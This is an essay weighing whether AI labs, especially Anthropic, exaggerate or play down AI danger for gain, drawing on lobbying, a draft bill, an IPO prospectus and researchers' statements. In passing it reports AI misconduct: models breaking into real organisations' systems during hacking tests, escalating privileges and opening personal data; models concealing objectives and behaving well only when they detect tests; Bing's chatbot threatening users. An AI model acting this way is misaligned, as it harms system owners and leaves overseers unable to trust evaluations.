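Customers such as hospitals want reassurance, since they gain nothing from software that might help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic seems to have understood this in 2023, when it introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its AI safety levels. Yew and Judge quote the company's promise that the policy would not "alter current uses of Claude or disrupt availability of our products".

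A lab could still profit by frightening customers about AI in general and reassuring them about its own models. If a lab does this, the exaggeration should appear in what it says about AI as a whole and about its competitors.

### Selling the bomb shelter

Sam Altman has accused Anthropic of using fear to market one of its own models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos, which it said was unusually good at finding ways to break into computer systems. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that Altman told the podcaster Ashlee Vance this was "clearly incredible marketing". He compared it to telling people that you have built a bomb and are about to drop it on them, but "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". He also suggested that some people in technology use safety as a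 reason to keep AI in the hands of a small group, and said that OpenAI would lean towards wider release.

A lab that restricts a product loses sales, so it profits from fear only if fear raises the price a lot. Suppose a lab could sell a model to 1,000 companies for $1 million each. If it admits only 40 of them, each has to pay $25 million for the lab to earn the same amount. Restriction is more likely to be profitable if it brings the lab customers later, or if the lab doesn't have enough computing power to serve everyone anyway. Altman's joke includes a price but gives no evidence about whether fear raises prices that much or whether either condition holds.

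He was also talking about a competitor while praising his own company's policy. OpenAI itself partly withheld GPT-2 in 2019, when it had no product to sell, so a lab can evidently hold a model back without planning to sell protection against it.

### Fear and favourable laws

The best-known accusation came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist serving as the White House's AI "czar". He posted on 14 October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and he also held it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was responding to Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who had shared an essay, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". Clark described himself in the essay as "deeply afraid" of where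 AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*).

Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Amodei also rejected the charge and likened his views to those of Vice President JD Vance, and that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended the company.

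Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules that govern them for their own benefit. In the classic version, which the economist George Stigler set out in 1971, established companies welcome strict rules because newcomers can't afford them. If complying with a law cost $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a startup with $20 million would spend half.

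The laws that Anthropic's critics have in mind mostly apply to the largest developers, so they don't fit this example well. SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, would have required documentation and reviews only for a narrow class of the most advanced models. Large parts of the technology industry still fought the bill "with all their might", according to AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*. If strict rules helped the biggest companies, more of them should have supported it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator and takes regulatory capture seriously, but it concedes that the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for barriers against competitors in recent decades.

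People who follow AI policy closely worry more about the opposite outcome. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024 with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Most interviewees were American, and the researchers approached nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The researchers asked what companies wanted from policymakers and how the companies tried to get it, and two of them coded the transcripts independently.

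Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that this applied. One said that the labs had yet to turn their models into successful products and so were not trying to protect them. The other said that legal barriers hardly matter when training a model already costs a billion dollars. A former congressional staffer described a subtler tactic, in which a large company gets its existing practices written into law so that only its competitors have to spend money to comply.

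In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts called agenda-setting an important way for companies to influence policy. Companies set the agenda by steering which problems policymakers discuss and how they discuss them. Warnings about catastrophe could do this, but so could talk of a race with China. Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy.

The study is small and nearly three years old, and it records what informed outsiders thought companies wanted. The interviewee who thought the labs had no successful products to protect could not give that reason now, after Anthropic's share sale.

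The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes a larger study of news coverage that supports the same conclusion. Researchers at four universities analysed articles published around major AI events and identified 27 patterns of corporate capture. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it means red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. Companies use all three to argue for fewer rules, and none requires them to say that AI is dangerous.

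Regulatory capture is a serious worry for AI in either direction, because governments know much less about the technology than the companies do. Policymakers who recognise this ask the experts, but *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that the companies supplying the expertise have their own interests at stake.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's lobbying is a more direct test of Sacks's theory. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI law that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon,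 a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

Even then, the Commerce Department would need a court order to block a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that the judge would have to consider the harm that blocking it might do to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Outside evaluators could certify themselves, and the labs they check could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, expects them to compete by offering cheap and undemanding audits. Yew and Judge had already compared AI evaluation to credit rating before the financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their bonds.

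The draft would also have overridden many state laws on frontier AI, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it would have affected state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not child-safety or civil-rights laws. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that four months earlier the company had told Congress not to block state rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. Anthropic could say that the draft was meant to be that law, but many safety advocates thought it fell far short.

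Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had also proposed overriding state law, in what became their FRONTIER Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers their June version. Hashim objects that Anthropic's draft would replace state laws with weaker rules than FRONTIER would. Anthropic's draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. He grants that it improves on FRONTIER in some respects, such as lab security and the handling of AI systems that escape containment.

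Sacks's theory fits this draft badly. A company that spreads fear to burden startups with regulation should want strict rules and many state laws, but Anthropic was proposing lighter rules and fewer state laws. Its proposal looks much more like the weak regulation that Wei and colleagues' interviewees worried about. Hashim thinks the Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic had left the company preoccupied with protecting itself from the government.

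At first Anthropic defended the draft as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Within days its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, Amodei said on 7 December that some congressional offices had asked for legislative language, that his team had gone beyond its task, and that he had not read the text himself. If so, the draft reveals little about Amodei's own beliefs, though it is still good evidence of what his lobbyists thought the company wanted.

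### Warnings that keep the law away

Several critics think fear helps the labs by delaying regulation, the opposite of what Sacks describes. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, contrasts the labs with the tobacco industry. In December 1953, cigarette executives decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives instead draw attention to harms that haven't happened yet. In 2023, while politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes, Musk and others called for a moratorium on new language models, which none of them observed. That September, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the warning about extinction and praised the American companies' voluntary rules. She later pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act.

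This sequence of events suggests that the warnings caused the change in policy, but Kayser-Bril does not show that they did. Musk and Altman were already sharing the fear privately in 2015, so the executives did not invent it for the occasion. They may well have found that a belief they already held had become useful. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives noticed the story worked than that they had a secret plan. Kherroubi Garcia (2026) similarly argues that executives who call AI dangerous are spreading fear, uncertainty and doubt, a tactic named in the 1970s, and that this helps them hold off regulators.

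Yew and Judge explain more carefully how this could work. Labs publish frameworks in which they promise specific safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a certain level of ability. They describe the tests as rigorous, which makes their own frameworks look adequate, and the science of testing as immature, which makes legislation look premature. In Anthropic's 2024 response to SB 1047, Amodei called the youth of this science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge compare the effect to backburning, in which firefighters deliberately burn a strip of land to deprive a wildfire of fuel. They don't claim that the safety work is useless. Their mechanism also doesn't require exaggeration, because a lab could give an accurate warning and then recommend that it be left to regulate itself.

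*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs and examines, premise by premise, the argument that talk of existential risk distracts people from the harm AI does today. According to the argument, this happens because such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they advocate self-regulation, lets companies turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future too.

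They accept that investment rose while people were talking about extinction. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. But they find no evidence that the talk caused the rise, and think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both. They say executives are prominent in the debate because of their power, and that tobacco and energy executives used their prominence to play down risks. They also doubt that companies consistently steer discussion towards future dangers. In 2024, for example, Google's chief executive publicly called some of its image generator's results "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. In legislation, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk, but signed several bills on deepfakes. They argue that attention to one danger needn't reduce attention to another, although they allow that some trade-offs are likely.

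The reply is convincing about distraction but less so about profit. Even if warnings do nothing for investment in AI as a whole, they could help one lab take money from another, and Newport's suspicion about share sales concerns this kind of gain. Having no evidence of a cause is also weaker grounds for doubting it than having searched systematically and found none. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the reply with the philosophers, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for the moratorium, so his employer has a stake in the answer, though that doesn't affect whether the reasoning is good.

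Swoboda and colleagues also point out that frightening people is a risky way to avoid regulation, because frightened voters tend to ask for more of it. This applies to every version of the exaggeration argument.

### The understatement argument

A lab could gain by understating the danger of its products, because frank warnings put off customers, invite regulation, and give anyone who sues the company evidence that it knew of the danger. On this view, labs say less than the evidence warrants.

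The argument that labs understate danger needs the same extra support as the argument that they exaggerate it, since a company may also keep quiet because it has nothing to report. Understatement is also harder to prove, because a critic has to find out what a company knew and left unsaid, while anyone can quote a warning that seems overblown.

When Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023, users found that it sometimes turned aggressive and threatened them. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, note that Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, though one would have helped other researchers. In 2024 whistleblowers alleged to the US financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning the authorities about safety. In nine of Wei and colleagues' interviews,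 experts said that companies manage information in their own favour, for example by disclosing less about GPT-4 than about earlier models. Wei and colleagues also report, citing earlier publications, that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

Fear of lawsuits could push a lab in either direction. People injured by a product can use the company's written admission of the danger against it, but a company that hid the danger may be worse off in court. In April 2026, Fortune described Illinois as a battleground between OpenAI and Anthropic as the state considered how far labs should be liable for disasters caused by AI.

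The past behaviour of other industries supports the argument that labs gain by understating danger. Casper and colleagues describe a "deny and delay" playbook that companies used over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, in which they cast doubt on the science and said it was too early to act. Kayser-Bril agrees that other industries, including nuclear power, behaved this way, which is why he finds the labs' behaviour so strange. If makers of dangerous products usually play down the danger, we should expect AI companies to do so too, unless AI differs in some relevant way.

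A lab can profit from warning about a danger when the danger comes from an ability that customers pay for. For example, a model's ability to find security holes makes it dangerous, but it is also part of what customers are buying. A tobacco company could never profit this way from a cancer warning, because cancer was never a reason to buy cigarettes. A lab wouldn't profit this way from warning that its chatbot threatens users either, because customers don't want that behavior.

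### Who profits from calm?

A financial stake can be a reason to doubt people who call warnings about AI overblown, as well as those who give the warnings. Casper and colleagues found an example in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, an article that called for strong evidence of risk before governments made far-reaching policy. The article did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to for-profit companies. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies such as Databricks and World Labs. In October 2024 the authors added a note that some of them had unlisted affiliations, but they did not name the affiliations.

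These were prominent people, and specialists would have known where many of them worked, but a legislator might not have. The five had a conflict of interest, meaning a stake in the outcome that could bias their judgment or statements, whether or not it did. Casper and colleagues show that the stake existed and that readers couldn't see it. They don't show that it affected what the article said, and 12 authors whom they list as having no such ties signed the same text.

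They also print three quotations and ask readers to guess which concern AI. One comes from a doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, one from an opponent of climate action in 1990, and one from a 2024 letter by members of Congress against SB 1047. The resemblance is striking, but it isn't proof, because people also ask for more evidence when the evidence really is thin.

Investors who dismiss the danger have more obvious interests. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, has argued that governments should not depart from existing rules until they understand what risks AI adds to those of ordinary computer systems. His firm owns stakes in many AI companies that would have to follow any new rules. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* reports that Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, was spending millions on his political agenda.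 His lobbyists were falsely telling people that researchers had "resolved" interpretability, the problem of working out how a model arrives at its answers. The same article reports that Meta had about thirty lobbyists. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, was sceptical of what he saw as speculative predictions about AI.

When Sacks attacked Anthropic, Gizmodo pointed out that he had made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of regulatory capture because they come from companies and investors who would themselves benefit from fewer rules.

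Investors who play down the danger can profit from their statements more directly than labs that warn about it. An investor who persuades a legislator that AI is harmless avoids the cost of a new law, while a lab that says AI might kill everyone has to hope its audience will be impressed rather than appalled. Self-interest therefore explains the reassurance somewhat better than the warnings, but the reassurance could still be true. Casado's question about added risk is a good one whoever asks it. Some people who aren't investors also doubt the danger, including the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of a catastrophe from AGI.

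### Timing, audience and content

Both arguments are about motives, which nobody can observe directly, but they lead to different expectations about what labs say, when, and to whom.

If labs exaggerate for gain, their warnings should cluster before product launches, funding rounds and votes on laws they want. If they understate for gain, they should say less about danger when alarm would hurt them most, such as after an accident. Product launches are a poor test because labs examine their models just before releasing them, so an honest lab would also have the most to report then. A share sale is a better test. Newport expects a company that is about to sell shares to emphasize the danger, while the understatement argument implies that it would play the danger down to avoid scaring investors.

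Private records would be even more revealing. A lab that exaggerates the danger should sound more worried in public than among its own staff, while one that understates it should have internal documents more alarming than anything its customers read. A lab that means what it says should sound much the same everywhere, though a research paper needs more detail than a television interview. Lobbying is also useful evidence, because labs should ask for rules that small competitors can't afford to follow if Sacks is right, and give grave speeches but prefer voluntary commitments if Kayser-Bril is. Anthropic's draft bill falls between the two accounts. It made evaluations compulsory, but its weak enforcement puts it closer to Kayser-Bril's.

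A lab gains most by exaggerating dangers that make its models look powerful, such as an ability to outwit the world's security experts, and by understating those that are merely embarrassing, such as a tendency to invent facts or leak a customer's data. The same company could do both, warning loudly about what its future models might do while saying little about the faults of the one on sale. Counting how often it mentions danger would not reveal this, because it could mention danger constantly and still hide the faults that its customers most need to know about.

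## Does a lab describe the danger differently to investors, the press and its own staff?

If a lab shades the truth about danger to suit its interests, it should describe the same danger differently to different audiences when it wants different things from them. Anthropic is a good test because its seven founders have controlled it throughout, while their reasons to give or soften a warning have varied with the audience. In autumn 2026 the company had to describe the danger to potential investors. Amodei had recently answered questions about the danger on television, and some of his researchers had written about it online in much blunter terms.

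### Why a prospectus is full of warnings

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. The prospectus must include a "risk factors" section, in which the company tells investors what could go wrong. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if the company left out something important, and they don't have to prove that it meant to deceive them. They can also sue the directors and the banks that sold the shares. A company that warned investors of the risk can point to that warning in court.

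Lawyers include dangers that they think very unlikely, because leaving one out can cost the company far more than including it. If they see a one in 1,000 chance that a missing sentence will lead to $10 billion in damages, leaving it out costs $10 million on average. Including it might put off a few buyers, but experienced investors expect a prospectus to contain a long list of risks. The SEC doesn't vouch for any of it, and the cover of Anthropic's prospectus carries the standard notice that no regulator has judged its accuracy.

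Legal caution explains a warning about catastrophe better than it explains the word "existential", though. Shareholders could sue after a smaller disaster, such as an attack that someone planned with Anthropic's models, but not after human extinction. Amodei's own record may explain the word. He had discussed human extinction in public for years, and a shareholder's lawyer could have quoted his interviews against a prospectus that omitted it.

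Companies also have a legal reason to admit what has already gone wrong. The federal appeals court that covers California has held, in cases against Alphabet and Facebook, that a company can mislead investors by describing a harm as only a possibility when it has already happened.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, has 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) puts the count at about 94 pages. The section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

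That length need not mean Anthropic is unusually worried about its product. The same comparison gives 50,400 words for Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, and hardly anyone considers those a threat to human survival, so a prospectus can be very long for other reasons. Anthropic's risk factors also cover hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments, the difficulty of keeping key staff, a legal fight with the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation. Scharpf was therefore wrong to describe all 90-odd pages as warnings about catastrophic or existential risk. SpaceX, which owns Musk's lab xAI, devoted only about 38 pages to all its risk factors.

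Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people "within our organization" share this concern. It says that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophe. Nolan also highlights a less dramatic passage on how Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including its safety research. A model that misbehaved inside the company could therefore corrupt the work meant to catch it.

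Anthropic also tells investors that it may be getting worse at measuring alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives. The Straits Times (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, describes a September draft that Reuters reviewed. In that draft the company wrote that models may notice when someone is testing them, and called this a "significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

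Anthropic's executives have sounded more optimistic on this subject. When a researcher resigned from the company that September, Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that executives at both Anthropic and OpenAI had been denying any inherent conflict between safety and capability. They said that more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time, though the consequences can be worse when they don't. Someone who heard only this would think alignment was improving, but an investor who read the prospectus would learn that some of that improvement might not be real, because a model that can recognise a test can behave well just for the test.

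Anthropic also disclosed embarrassing facts to investors. Mills reports that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests of their hacking ability. One found a password, used it to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight. The understatement argument implies that a company would hide such incidents just before selling shares. The disclosure is good evidence that the law works but weaker evidence that Anthropic is candid by nature, because the press had been reporting on break-ins by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models since the summer, and after the rulings against Alphabet and Facebook it would have been rash to call them hypothetical.

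### Safety as a selling point

The founders also use the danger to promote the company. In a letter to prospective shareholders, they write that they started Anthropic largely to help the world get AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. The September draft contains a plainer commercial claim, that building reliable and secure AI is a collective responsibility and "the market will reward it".

If they are right about the market, Anthropic could profit by frightening customers about AI in general while reassuring them about Claude. The prospectus does the first, but the account of Anthropic's own models breaking into computers does little to reassure customers about Claude.

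Elsewhere in the draft, the company was less confident about the reward. It said the returns on its safety spending were unclear, the work was "resource-intensive", and it had to divide limited funds between safety, computing power and expensive staff. The Straits Times notes that the company did not disclose how much it spends on safety research. Earlier in September, the company had said that safety took about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. An investor could reasonably conclude that safety is good for the brand but that its financial value is unknown.

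### Candid or muted?

Mills calls the prospectus "an unusually candid warning", while Mowshowitz thinks it plays down the danger. They can both be right, because Mills is comparing Anthropic with other companies that have sold shares, few if any of which have warned that their product might end the human race, and Mowshowitz is comparing the prospectus with what he takes Anthropic's leaders to believe.

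He complains that Anthropic always describes existential risk in the passive voice, without saying who is creating it, and treats most alignment problems as prosaic defects that competent engineers will eventually fix. In his view, Anthropic wants credit for a grand mission while sounding "as much as possible like a normal company", and it understates how much money it would give up for safety. Investors would have good reason to dislike hearing that. On the cover, Anthropic does tell them that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance their financial interests against the responsible development of AI. A special share also gives the founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, so investors who object can't outvote them.

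Mowshowitz has a point about the wording. "Could pose" can describe a one-in-a-million chance or a one-in-four chance, and a buyer deciding how much to worry would want to know which the company meant.

His best evidence comes from the prospectus's discussion of recursive self-improvement. In June, Anthropic had published the report that annoyed Newport, about AI agents improving themselves beyond human control. Four months later, on Mowshowitz's reading, it told investors that "closing the loop", its phrase for the same process, was the core of its business plan, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed. The day before the share sale, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, signed a joint statement making a similar accusation. The statement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), argues that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI escaping human control, "yet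 races to build it first".

A technology can be both dangerous and necessary for staying in business, so Anthropic isn't contradicting itself. But someone who read only the June report would probably think the company hoped to prevent or delay self-improvement, while an investor would think the company had to achieve it soon.

### Amodei in print and on television

Amodei has always spoken openly about the danger in general. In a January 2026 essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", which Axios quotes at length, he warned of a serious risk of a major biological attack, "with casualties potentially in the millions or more". But he said he would bet against such attacks happening the moment they became widely possible.

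Amodei was less friendly to people whose main fear is extinction. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei's essay likens some of their warnings to religion and science fiction. He finds this hypocritical from the head of a company called Anthropic, who opened the essay by quoting a science-fiction novel.

A few months earlier, the headline of Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) quoted Amodei as seeing "a 25% chance that things go really, really badly". Nolan gives Amodei's range as 10 to 25 percent and describes it as the probability that AI destroys humanity. These may be different predictions, because things could also go really, really badly through a permanent dictatorship or a terrible war that left billions of people alive. Even so, a 10 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people means 800 million expected deaths.

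On 13 September 2026, with the share sale approaching, Amodei said "We need to slow down" and, about the risks, "For too long the industry lied", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Ortutay reports that he also warned that month that in six months to a year an AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents and seize control of the whole internet. These warnings fit Newport's theory that labs talk up danger before selling shares. But models had just broken into real companies' systems, which would also have alarmed someone with no shares to sell.

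Amodei also published an essay of nearly 4,000 words calling on the industry to pace itself. Ten days later Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model. Its draft prospectus described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier, and Mowshowitz reads the final version as saying that Anthropic won't slow down alone. Amodei can want everyone to slow down and refuse to go first without contradicting himself. But viewers who heard "We need to slow down" may not have noticed the condition that other labs slow down too, which investors could read in the prospectus.

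Also in September, the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in an interview, "Do you earnestly believe that AI could kill all humans?" Nate Soares, a prominent advocate of the view that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, discusses the interview in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, published under his online name (So8res, 2026). By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject to Coxon, who had just resigned, and insisted that Coxon was not mainly worried about Anthropic. Amodei came closest to answering when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

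Soares calls Anthropic's communications "slimy", and this example does look bad. Amodei has publicly put the chance of disaster as high as one in four, so he could have said yes. He was franker with Cooper the previous November, when he said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few AI leaders, himself included, deciding the technology's future (Rogelberg 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*).

There are kinder explanations for the September answer. Someone thinking of the other 90 percent could naturally describe 10 percent as "not all that high." American securities rules also restrict what a company can say in public while it prepares a share sale, so Anthropic's lawyers may have wanted him to say as little as possible. Soares is also a critic, and he chose the moment that best supports his case. Finally, *We Asked Nine AI Models If They Want to Kill Everyone* (2026), an editorial on the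 machine-run site The Stochastic Parrot and so a weak source, reports that Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

Amodei's remark about Coxon had some basis, too. On PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), Amrith Ramkumar, the Wall Street Journal reporter who had interviewed Coxon, said that Coxon "wasn't knocking Anthropic" and thought no private company could do this safely. But Coxon had also written that neither of his employers was acting responsibly, and he rejected Amodei's version almost at once.

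### Jacob Coxon and his colleagues

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why on X. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, mostly at OpenAI, and had moved to Anthropic a few months earlier, attracted by its reputation for safety. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first".

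Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reports that he wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." He said many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", and that he had heard the same people express fear in private. If he is right, they understate the danger in public, which is the opposite of what the exaggeration argument claims.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, stressed that he was speaking only for himself and said that "the more senior the employee,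 the more concerned they are".

This would be a strange kind of hype, though a cynic could call it hype as well, since Hubinger and Marks still worked for a company that was about to sell shares. Telling the world that AI might kill everyone makes the product sound powerful, but adding that the company has no plan for controlling it makes the company sound reckless. Cooper also took the wording of his question from Hubinger's reply. Amodei could have used an answer his own head of alignment science had already given, but by Soares's account he didn't.

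Coxon himself is harder to accuse of talking up the share price. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026), citing Axios, reports that he gave up his Anthropic shares when he left. He had worked there so briefly that these may have been mostly promised shares rather than shares he already owned, though even a promise was worth a lot ten weeks before the sale. On PBS, Ramkumar said the resignation counted against Sacks's theory of regulatory capture, since Coxon no longer stood to gain from rules that favoured his employer. He did gain a large audience, and Goertzel says he was already worried before he joined the labs.

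Coxon's testimony has limits. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News pointed out that he revealed no private information about either company. Forlini wanted emails, screenshots or at least examples. The complaint matters most for his claim about private fear, because he named no executive and quoted no conversation. An executive could tell a colleague that the future scares him and tell a reporter that the risks are serious but manageable, with the same probability in mind both times. To show otherwise, Coxon would have to report an estimate that somebody gave in private.

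Hubinger and Marks confirm that people at Anthropic hold the belief, but not that executives disguise it. Marks's remark about senior staff comes closest to showing that they do, since it implies that the people who speak for the company are among the most frightened in it. Senior staff may be more frightened because many of them joined early, when the company was recruiting heavily from the AI safety community.

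There is also some support beyond these three. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter calling for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development. The Axios reporters write that dozens of people inside the companies had sounded "increasingly spooked" to them over several months, but they concede that warnings this vague are "impossible to validate or appraise".

Founders' private statements don't necessarily reflect what they really think, because founders have to keep researchers who could easily find work elsewhere. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes strong pressure on Anthropic to appear to share its staff's values in order to keep their talent and loyalty. An executive has a reason to sound frightened when speaking to safety researchers, just as he has a reason to sound sensible when speaking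 to Anderson Cooper. The same doubt applies to Altman's private messages to Musk in 2015. Still, it would be hard to keep up such an act for years in front of colleagues who test the same models.

### The claims side by side

| Speaker | Audience | Incentive | Strength of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September 2025 | Press and public | Influence on policy, a name for foresight | 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" |
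| Amodei, January 2026 essay | General readers and policymakers | Influence on policy, a name for foresight | Serious risk of a biological attack that could kill millions |
| Amodei to Cooper, September 2026 | Television viewers | Calm customers and investors before the share sale | Chance that things go wrong "not all that high" |
| Anthropic's prospectus, October 2026 | Investors | Protection from lawsuits, and a good share price | AI "could pose" existential risks |
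| Hubinger, September 2026 | Colleagues and public | Standing among safety researchers, and his employer's success | More than 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Public and other lab researchers | Attention, but no shares | AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade |

The mildest wording on extinction comes from Amodei's interview with Cooper and from the prospectus, where Anthropic had the most money at stake. The bluntest comes from two researchers speaking for themselves. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the exaggeration argument were right. It suggests that when Anthropic changes how it describes extinction for commercial reasons, it plays down the risk.

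But the evidence is thin. Most of the rows compare different people, and Hubinger, whose job is to study how models go wrong, may be more worried than his boss. Amodei is the only person who appears more than once, and Cooper asked him about AI killing everyone, which is a narrower question than whether things will go badly. Amodei also made alarming statements elsewhere that September, which doesn't fit a simple policy of reassurance. Even if someone does soften a belief in public, the private version could still be far too gloomy.

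Amodei's tone seems to depend less on the size of the danger than on who would be to blame for it. He speaks vividly about terrorists with biological weapons and about an industry that lied. When Cooper asked whether Anthropic's own technology could kill everyone, he became vague and turned to whether Coxon had really meant Anthropic. This is roughly what Zarkesh would expect, since he thinks the company is biased mainly in how it judges other developers. The warning about swarms of agents is an exception, because Anthropic's own models could presumably form one.

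## Do the labs act as if they believed their warnings?

Amodei loses nothing by softening his words for a television interview, so his words alone can't show how much danger he sees. His company's conduct is better evidence when it includes things a lab wouldn't do if it thought the danger was small. Anthropic has held back models, moved staff to safety work and defied the Pentagon. It has also signed huge deals for the computing power to build the systems it warns about, and has withdrawn a promise to stop if it couldn't make them safe.

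### Costly signals and cheap talk

Economists worked out which actions reveal a belief by thinking about job applicants. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considered employers who can't tell productive applicants from unproductive ones. Suppose a productive worker is worth 2 to the employer and an unproductive one 1. An unproductive worker would need 1 in extra wages to make up for the effort of a year's study, and a productive worker would need half as much. If employers pay 2 to anyone who has studied for a year and a half, and 1 to everyone else, the extra 1 is enough for the productive worker, who needs 0.75, but not for the unproductive worker, who needs 1.5. Only the productive worker enrols, so employers can tell from the diploma who is productive, even if the course taught nothing.

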